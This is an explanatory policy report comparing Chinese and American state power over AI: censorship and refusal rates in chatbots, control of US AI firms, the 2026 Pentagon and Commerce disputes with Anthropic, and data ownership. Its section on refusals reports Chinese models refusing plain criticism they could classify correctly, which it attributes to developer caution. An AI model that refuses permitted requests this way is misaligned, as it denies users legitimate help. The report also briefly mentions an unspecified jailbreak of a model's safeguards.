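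Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles may have moved it more than they would move a frontier model. But commercial models show the same tendency. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries and found that models portray governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That comparison shows only a correlation, but together with the training experiment it is good evidence that a state can influence a model it does not own or control by filling the web with its own text and removing the alternatives.

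### Why do American models refuse questions about China?

In Liu and colleagues' study, American models refused 23% of requests set in China and none of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. The CAC has no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic, so a model can treat China differently without a Chinese regulator requiring it. One possible reason is user safety, since helping someone organise a petition in Beijing could endanger them. The models may also have learned from text on Chinese websites that the subject is sensitive. The study can't distinguish these explanations, which might also account for a small part of the Chinese models' refusals.

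Governments and company owners outside China also try to influence the politics of models. Ball and Hackemann cite the Trump administration's pressure on American companies and Elon Musk's public promises to "fix" Grok answers he disliked. Neither is equivalent to China's requirement that every company pass a test before launch.

### State orders and developers' caution

The simplest explanation for the Chinese models' refusals is that the law requires them. The timing is consistent with this, since the ChatGLM model that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect and refused far less than the three Chinese models released later. But ChatGLM also came from a university laboratory, which may have had different priorities, and Pan and Xu do not claim that regulation caused the difference.

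Developers evidently also have some freedom. Even without ChatGLM, refusal rates in that study ranged from 32% to 60% among companies subject to the same law. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) measured how favourably 19 models described 3,991 political figures. The Chinese models fell into two groups, those aimed at international users and those aimed at domestic ones, which would be surprising if one set of orders determined every answer.

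Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models refuse so much plain criticism because they can't tell it apart from organising. They had the models classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four Chinese models never refused to do this, and they correctly labelled 95% of the critical requests as not involving mobilisation. The models could therefore usually tell criticism from organising, even though they often refused to write plain criticism.

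The most plausible explanation is that developers are being cautious. A banned answer could lead to an inspection or a suspension, while an unnecessary refusal only annoys a user, as long as the model still passes the test of questions it must answer. Vague phrases in the rules, such as "harming the national image", give developers more reason to refuse. On this account, the state chooses the forbidden subjects and developers decide how many related questions to refuse as well. Liu and colleagues could not exclude two other causes: the influence of state media in training data and a general caution left over from other safety training. A good test would compare one company's models just before and after a change in the rules.

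### Does censorship make models less capable?

Censorship makes models worse at the subjects it covers. A model that invents a Japanese scientist when asked who Liu Xiaobo was is less useful to a student, and an analyst who follows Chinese politics may need a different model. There is little sign that censorship makes models worse at other tasks. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro lagged most in hacking and abstract puzzles, which have no obvious connection to political content. The classification results also suggest that models can still identify the political distinctions they refuse to act on.

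These signs are indirect. To measure how much political screening weakens a model, a laboratory would have to train the same model with and without it and compare the two on ordinary tests. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The result would probably depend on where the screening is applied. Heavy screening of training data could remove useful history and journalism along with the banned material, while a filter on the running service can't reduce the underlying model's ability.

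A two-month filing is a substantial delay when the capability lag is about six months, though it holds up only the public launch in China, not the research. The delay may affect established laboratories less than new ones, since the standard calls for a company to repeat its own safety assessment after an important update. Companies also have to pay people to review examples, update keyword lists every week and monitor the service, but this is probably a minor expense for a company that spends billions on chips.

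## Who controls American AI companies, and what can the government make them do?

Founders and the boards they helped design control America's leading AI companies. The federal government deals with these companies mainly as a customer and a regulator. In 2026 it tried twice to overrule one of them, Anthropic. In February the Pentagon demanded that the company drop two limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused, and has since won in one federal court and lost in another. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut foreigners off from its two best models. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and no court examined the order.

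### Founders, boards and a trust

Ordinary shareholders have little say in most of these companies.

| Company | Who has the deciding votes |
|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes on a much smaller share of the stock |
| Google (Alphabet) | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of the votes |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through a majority of the votes in SpaceX, its parent since February 2026 |
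| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation that appoints the board |
| Anthropic | A trust that elects most of the board, and seven co-founders on most other matters |

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, it described who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so a decision that costs the company money doesn't make them poorer. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their own company. Fortune reported that they keep this vote even if they give away the rest of their stock, but that it lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the holding company. The trust's power has no end date, but its terms can be amended.

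Public investors in Anthropic will therefore get a claim on its profits but almost no influence over what it refuses to sell. Liang Wenfeng has similar control over DeepSeek, so concentrated private control exists in both the United States and China.

Legal control of a company can also be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it could not run the company without its staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

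### What the government can require

The government can set terms for the AI it buys. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. The order covers only what the government buys, whereas China's content rules cover nearly every public chatbot. A company may sell the public a different model or decline federal business. But maintaining two versions costs money, so terms meant for agencies could still affect the public model.

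The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further by letting the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. It isn't clear whether the president could use this power to make a company supply a model without its usual restrictions, since that is arguably a different product from the one the company sells. Emergency powers also have limits. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

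States regulate AI developers too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These laws mostly require companies to disclose information and, unlike China's filing system, don't require approval before launch.

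Export law gives Washington its fastest way to stop a model, as the June order showed.

### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

The best public account of the first dispute is Judge Rita Lin's 59-page ruling in the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two sides agreed on most of the facts in it.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. After delivering the model, Anthropic could not see how the military used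 it and had no technical means of enforcing the terms, so it had to rely on the contract.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and some kinds of surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats implied contradictory views of Claude, as too dangerous to use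 and as too important to do without.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. That order would have barred them from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

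Agencies began blocking Claude the same day, before the Pentagon had completed the paperwork. On 2 March Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memo justifying the label. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two courts

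Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his actions in different courts. The older law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a military system. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

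| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the older-law label for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the 2018-law label while the case went on |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Ruled all three actions unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the 2018-law label by two votes to one |

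By the time Lin gave the August ruling, the government had backed away from its most alarming claim, that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that no statute authorised the ban on contractors' business with Anthropic. It still argued that the Pentagon could not trust a company that had been so hostile in the press. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, without first giving it a chance to respond. Lin also wrote that the older law is aimed at covert sabotage, which does not include a vendor openly insisting on its contract terms.

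In the California case, Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) deals only with the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed summary on a small news site, explains the reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law does not require a bad motive and that its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic may have no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Claude because the company refused an essential contract term, not because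 of its views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson, whom the first President Bush appointed, dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she took Congress to mean deliberate deception. At the hearing in May she had called the label "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She warned in her dissent that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

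The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older and narrower law. They disagree about motive. The majority's account explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, because the deadline concerned a contract term and Amodei had been giving similar warnings about AI for years without being penalized. It doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military, or why Michael kept negotiating with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat. Lin's account fits those facts better. The Pentagon probably had both motives, and a court that looks only at the narrower action will see mostly the contract dispute.

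On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal against Lin's March order is on hold in another appeals court.

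### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The Pentagon has a case even if Anthropic would never sabotage anything. Voters elect the president, who answers for how the military fights, but they didn't elect Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument is serious because if several suppliers each banned different uses, officers might have to check a company's terms of service before an operation. Michael complained that Anthropic had once suggested the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for an exception.

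But the Pentagon could have avoided the problem by buying another model. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and Amodei offered more than once to help the military switch. The argument about a veto justifies refusing to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but not punishing the company in markets that have nothing to do with the military. It also depends on the law already limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons well enough, which Anthropic doubted.

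### Which checks worked against the Pentagon?

Anthropic did not back down, so the Pentagon did not get the clause, although OpenAI announced its own agreement with the military within hours of Trump's order. Refusing was still risky. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about the company, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue alone by several billion dollars.

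The courts blocked some of these measures. Lin's first order, 17 days after Anthropic sued, stopped both the ban on contractors' business and the government-wide ban. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second label. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That label still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including the parts that contractors supply.

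Congress contributed very little. The older law requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that left this out, and Lin noted that Congress did not ask for more information. This fits the V-Dem scores, in which legislative constraints on the president have fallen much faster than judicial ones.

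Publicity won Anthropic the support of an unusual coalition, which included 149 former judges, retired military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. But if Lin is right about the motive, Anthropic's public statements also provoked the punishment.

### The letter of 12 June

The second case began on a Friday evening, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone worldwide, including Americans (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

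The government has never published the letter, so outsiders can only infer its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, thinks Commerce most likely relied on its export regulations. These treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Officials can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without public notice or comment. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (Just Security, 2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China. Commerce had never used one this broadly, and no one had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model before.

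The legal argument depends on what Anthropic was exporting. Model weights fit the regulations best, because they are technology that someone could send abroad. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so a control on weights would affect the company's foreign engineers and hardly any of its users. Commerce could instead treat dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as the controlled technology. That might justify blocking some answers, but a total ban would also require evidence that Anthropic's filters didn't work. The broadest option is to treat any use of the model from abroad as an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of online software, so in January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to it, a bill that would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that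 power.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards). He said it could help someone make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

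Outsiders would need the letter and the test results to tell whether the order came from a grudge. The best reasons to suspect one are that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But if Sacks' account is accurate, officials knew of a specific jailbreak in one company's product and asked the company to fix it before they issued the order. Most people want a government to act on such reports at least sometimes.

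Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. It had lasted 18 days.

### Why no court reviewed the June order

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because a company may turn down a contract, but it could not safely refuse Commerce because deliberately breaking export law is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Suing Commerce would also have been harder than the March lawsuit. Several of Anthropic's successful claims in California relied on the ordinary law on suing federal agencies, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from that law. Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on constitutional arguments, or on showing that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers.

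Timing also made a suit less attractive. Lin had taken 17 days to issue the first order against the Pentagon, which is fast for a federal case. At that speed, a court would have ruled on the June letter one day before Commerce withdrew it. Judges can issue emergency orders within days, but they seldom do so when the government claims national security and the evidence is secret. A government order that lasts two or three weeks can therefore avoid almost all court review, and a company that wants its product back will usually prefer to negotiate.

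Publicity was the main check that worked. Anthropic announced the order the same day and described what it required. Sacks then had to defend it in public, and within three days lawyers had published detailed doubts about its legal basis. According to Rozenshtein, both sides wanted a quick settlement, and the government wanted one because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. That worry may have shortened the ban more than any legal argument did.

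### Proposals to license or block models

Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should write proper standards if the government wants to block and unblock frontier models. The letter also put Anthropic in an odd position, because days earlier Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model that outside testing shows to be unacceptably dangerous. He had also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but the June order came with no published standard.

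In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress and objected that model evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

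Under this proposal, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale in June if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, because no judge would have found an imminent catastrophe. If Sacks is right, a dangerous product might have remained available during the hearing. A law could allow both speed and review, for example by letting officials suspend a model for a few days and then requiring them to convince a judge. It would also have to limit export letters, or officials could keep using those to avoid the court.

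In November Amodei proposed a broader law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic could afford audits that a new laboratory could not, but the strength of the objection depends on which developers Congress exempts. The New York law, for instance, applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

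### How different is this from China?

Both governments can stop a model, and both have forced a private company to withdraw a product without publishing their full reasons. China did this with DiDi's apps, and the United States did it with Fable 5. The Pentagon case also uncomfortably resembles the case of Jack Ma's Ant Group, because in both the government acted within days of public criticism.

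Ma afterwards gave up control of Ant, while Amodei still runs Anthropic and still criticises the government. Anthropic sued, and a judge made the Pentagon defend its reasons. The government had to file its entire record on the court's public docket, including the emails that undercut its claims. Employees of Anthropic's competitors filed a brief telling a court that the government was wrong. It's hard to imagine engineers at Alibaba doing the same for Moonshot, or a Chinese court ruling that a minister had punished a company for its opinions.

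Voting is a slower check. Americans elected a new House of Representatives in November 2026, but voters in a national election weigh so many issues that the result shows little about their views on a dispute over one company's contract. Elections restrain officials mainly because officials know that they will eventually lose office and that their successors may examine their records.

Critics of this comparison argue that informal pressure is narrowing the difference, because a company can learn to comply without losing in court. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from one of the associations that supported Anthropic, says the September ruling increased uncertainty for contractors. If the next supplier quietly accepts every demand,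 there will be no lawsuit and nothing for the press to report. An outsider would then find it about as hard to tell obedience from business sense as it is with Moonshot and its Cayman company. The June order strengthens this argument because it showed that Washington can shut down a leading product before any formal check has time to work.

The critics are right about the direction of change, but they underestimate how much companies can still resist the government. Within six months, Anthropic defied a president, kept most of its customers and won a ruling that the government had broken the Constitution. No Chinese AI company has done anything comparable. Government pressure is also less effective when companies can expect a hearing, because those that think they might win have a reason to fight. Whether they expect to win depends heavily on how judges read a few words in the 2018 law. Frazier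 (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words describe narrower threats. If the full court agrees, a secretary will need evidence of something like sabotage before using this label. If the ruling stands, the label could be applied to any contractor that openly enforces its own terms, so most contractors will probably decide not to set any.

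## Who holds the data, and what does state ownership of it change?

An American company can refuse a government contract for its model, but it often has to hand over customer data when an agency makes a valid legal request. Chinese companies also have to hand over data, but no independent judge reviews the requests. Both governments also hold large stores of data. China has gone further than the United States in treating data as an economic resource, and police video has measurably helped its facial recognition firms. There is little evidence that state data gives Chinese language models a similar advantage.

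### Data as a factor of production

In April 2020 China's leadership added data to its official list of factors of production, the basic inputs of an economy, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. The aim is for data to be used beyond the offices and firms that collected it. A National Data Administration, under the main planning agency, has led this effort since 2023, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People’s Republic of Data* (2026).

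Ownership rules written for land work poorly for data, because many people can use the same records at once. A Chinese policy from December 2022 therefore separates the right to hold data, the right to process and use it, and the right to operate products made from it (translated in CSET's *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council on Constructing* (2023)). For example, a delivery company might hold records of its journeys and let an analytics firm process them. The analytics firm could then sell traffic forecasts to shops without showing them the records.

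In July 2026 the National Data Administration issued trial rules for registering these rights. They cover who may run a register and how to handle objections, according to USITO's *NDA released the Guidelines for Data Property Rights Registration (Trial)*. The National Law Review's translation of the rules calls all three "property rights", but China still has no clear rule on who owns data. The commission compares this to urban land, which the Chinese state owns and leases out. In the short run, the money from data goes to whoever collects or processes it, rather than to the people it describes. Collectors can't be sure of keeping that income, since a later law could assign ownership to someone else.

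Chinese public bodies use licensed operation, authorising operators to turn government data into products and services, sometimes for a fee, while the raw records are supposed to stay where they are. The deputy head of the National Data Administration describes this as a complement to publishing data openly (Fan 2025, *China working to boost 'authorized operation of public data'*). Chen, Zhou and Dong (2026) trace the system to a central policy of September 2024 and three sets of rules from January 2025 on licensing, registration and pricing. They think it is still unsettled how to balance public benefit against profit and how to keep operators from becoming monopolies. Under the administration's rules, a registration normally lasts three years and can be renewed.

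### What the Chinese state owns and what it can only demand

The state comes closest to ownership with public data, which includes tax files, police video, public hospital records and data that companies generate while providing public services. Even here, the law is clearer about who controls the data than about who owns it. For example, Guangdong province forbids government offices to treat public data as their private property, according to DigiChina's *China Wants to Put Data to Work as an Economic Resource*. That rule is aimed at officials who hoard data.

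The state does not own Alibaba's sales records, Tencent's messages or the text DeepSeek trains on. The 2022 policy gives companies the right to hold, use and earn money from the data they produce, as long as it involves neither personal information nor the public interest. Government agencies may obtain company data "in accordance with law" and must respect limits on its use. Companies are supposed to get consent for personal data, though the state can authorise certain bodies to use personal data that concerns national security.

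The Chinese state can demand data from companies, but that power has not been enough to create a market for data. China's largest data exchanges each handle at most a few billion yuan of trade a year, while estimates of the whole data market exceed 200 billion yuan. Government bodies and state-owned firms made most of the early sales. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that technology companies are reluctant to list their best data, partly because they remember the crackdown that began with Ant Group. An official can order a company to produce a particular customer's messages, but can't easily tell whether the company is offering its best data for sale.

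### Who can refuse, and who can review?

Three Chinese laws matter most for the state's access to data. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work and keep it secret. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data for national security or a criminal investigation. The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, applies to government bodies as well as companies, but a government body need not tell people that it is using their data if doing so would impede its duties.

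The intelligence law covers lawful intelligence work and includes a promise to respect citizens' rights. This is narrower than the reading of some American officials, who see a duty to hand over anything at any time. The Data Security Law also requires "strict approval procedures". But the approval comes from within the security system, and a company that thinks a demand is unlawful has no independent court to go to. These laws do give Chinese people some protection from companies. After a law professor sued a safari park in Hangzhou that had demanded visitors' face scans, a court ordered the park to delete his data. A similar suit against the Ministry of State Security seems very unlikely to succeed.

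American agencies have several routes to data, and the checks vary a great deal.

| Route | Who approves it | Can the holder refuse? | Who can review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: demand by police or state security | Officials within the security system | No; the fine is up to 500,000 yuan | Higher officials and the Party |
| US: search warrant | A judge, in advance | It can ask a court to cancel the warrant | Ordinary courts |
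| US: Section 702 | A secret court approves yearly rules, not each target | It can challenge the order in that court | The secret court, Congress and sometimes ordinary courts |
| US: purchase from a data broker | The agency itself | Yes, but brokers want to sell | Almost nobody, unless the purchase becomes known |
| US: pooling of federal records | The president and agency heads | States can sue over data they supplied | Ordinary courts |

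The warrant is the strongest of these checks. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about 127 days of records, that police need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But the government needs a warrant only when it compels someone to hand over data. Phone apps also collect location data, and brokers sell it. The FBI told the Senate in March that it buys such data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). Cox (2026), in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, reported from an internal document that the border agency CBP has tracked phones with data from the online advertising industry. No judge reviews such sales, and nobody represents the person being tracked. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, wants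 Congress to make agencies disclose what data they buy and how they use it.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The collection constantly sweeps in messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*. Courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to search the collected messages for an American's name. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April and the path for reauthorization* notes that a federal appeals court and a trial court in New York supported a warrant requirement, while the secret surveillance court rejected the argument. Companies can contest orders to hand over data but rarely win. Yahoo fought one in 2008 under a forerunner of Section 702, was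 threatened with fines of $250,000 a day, and lost.

Congress let Section 702 expire in June 2026 because members could not agree on renewal terms, including a warrant requirement. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that collection has continued because existing court orders remain valid until 17 March 2027. Supporters of renewal now hope to add it to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, according to Guariglia (2026) in *EFF to Congress*. Congress did little for Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute, but it may force a change in surveillance by failing to agree, whereas China's legislature has never let a surveillance power lapse over its members' objections.

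The federal government also has its own records, which it used to keep mostly separate. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's records without consent, but it has many exceptions. That June, the Supreme Court let the administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, see Social Security records while a lawsuit about that access continued. DataGovHub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China’s AI Strategy* argues that by creating "a unified federal data set" the administration is copying parts of China's data policy. The comparison is fair as to the pooling of records, which can let one official learn more about a person than separate offices' records would. China has no equivalent to lawsuits like the Social Security case, although that case did not stop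 DOGE's access.

### How police video became shop software

The best evidence that state data can help AI companies comes from facial recognition. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studied Chinese firms that had police contracts. In 2018, for instance, a city police department in Heilongjiang hired a firm to build a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm with access to such images can train an algorithm on them, then adapt it for shops that want to track customers' movements.

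Their model has one equation for commercial software and one for government software:

q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c)

q_g = F_g(d_g, d_p, s, n_g)

The government data d_g and the firm's private data d_p appear in both equations, because using data for one product doesn't use it up. The same is true of s, which stands for other shareable inputs such as software for managing large datasets. But an engineer who spends the day on a police system can't spend it on a shop system, so each equation has its own labor term, n. A police contract could therefore increase a firm's commercial output by providing data or reduce it by taking up its engineers' time.

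To find out which effect is larger, Beraja and colleagues combined nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with official software registrations. They couldn't see what data each firm received, so they used the number of police cameras per person in the area as a proxy. A contract counted as data-rich if the area had more cameras per person than the median when the contract was signed. Of the firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency, 387 got a data-rich one and 532 a data-scarce one.

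The data-rich firms were older and had more capital to begin with, so a direct comparison of the two groups would be misleading. The researchers instead measured how each firm's output changed after its first contract, then compared that change between the groups. This removes fixed differences between firms and the benefits that come with any police contract, such as money and prestige.

Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released 1.9 more commercial products (with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 2.9) than firms with data-scarce contracts, an increase of 20.2% over the pre-contract level. They also released 2.9 more government products, 51.9% more than with a data-scarce contract. Commercial output therefore grew even though the firms were doing more work for the state.

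The main rival explanation is that places with many cameras are also rich or politically important, so contracts there bring better customers and connections. The result held when the researchers excluded Beijing, Shanghai, and contracts in a firm's home province, and when they controlled for local income and contract size. The two groups' output also did not differ significantly before their contracts. This evidence for a causal effect is fairly convincing, although the study counts products rather than profits, and its classifier identified the intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time.

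Most of the growth in commercial products was associated with having a police contract at all, or with whatever enabled a firm to win one, rather than with the extra data. Even firms with data-scarce contracts released about 5.8 more products over the three years, after allowing for the general trend. The extra data accounts for another 1.9. The study also doesn't show that China as a whole got more software, since a firm with exclusive police data may discourage rivals from entering the market.

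### Does this carry over to language models?

A language model learns mostly from public text, synthetic data (text that other models generate) and, increasingly, records of how people use it. Police video is of little use for training one. Official text matters, but the Chinese state publishes it for anyone to use. Waight and colleagues found so much state media in a public training dataset that American developers evidently have it too. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says developers have largely exhausted the open web, which now gives nobody much of an advantage.

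Generating synthetic data takes compute and a strong model, and the United States leads in both. Chinese laboratories can get some synthetic data through distillation, which Cory (2026) told the commission adds "a new dimension" to China's efforts to acquire data. OpenAI and Anthropic probably also have better usage data, because their sales are far larger than those of their Chinese rivals and so they likely see more of the difficult professional work that developers want to learn from. Chinese laboratories also miss some usage data when they publish weights, since they never see the questions put to downloaded copies.

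The mechanism could still work where the state has data that nobody else can get and a company can build a product from it. Beraja and colleagues suggest maps and health as examples. Robotics is another candidate, because recordings of people and machines handling objects are scarce. China has state-funded centres in several cities where people train humanoid robots. These centres could help robot makers as police cameras helped facial recognition firms, but nobody has yet measured whether they do.

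### The claim of a general Chinese data advantage

The claim owes much to the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who argued in 2018 that successful AI needed big data, computing power and strong, but not necessarily elite, engineers. China had an enormous population that spent much of its life on phones, and a government that collected data with few restraints. Former premier Li Keqiang said government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. Nobody could really measure that share, but it gives an idea of the state's role.

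But holding data doesn't guarantee that it can be used to train AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) found that, outside of surveillance, institutional and technical obstacles kept Chinese agencies from sharing data efficiently with companies. By 2025 China's local and provincial governments had published 478,205 open datasets, more than the 363,521 on the US government's site this August, but 85% of the data on the Chinese platforms was incomplete in 2023. The National Data Administration's count of more than 500 petabytes of "high-quality" datasets measures storage size, which is a poor guide to training value because an hour of repetitive factory video can take up more space than a library of textbooks.

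If China had a general advantage in data, its models should do better than its compute would predict. Chinese laboratories do get a lot from few chips, but efficient designs and distillation explain that at least as well as a data advantage would. American companies also collect data from billions of people outside the United States. China probably does have an advantage in surveillance video and, as Luong argues, may be building one in factory data. The commission's evidence that the data exchanges are disappointing is more credible because its job is to warn Congress about Chinese strengths, which gives it reason to look for them.

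### Who has power over a patient's records?

Health records show how these rules affect people. Public hospitals treat most Chinese patients, so under the 2022 policy most of their records are public data, though privacy law still protects the personal details. The city of Datong includes medicine in its licensing scheme. Its government describes a security arrangement that involves the department in charge, the operator, the developer and the office that supplied the data, but not the patient.

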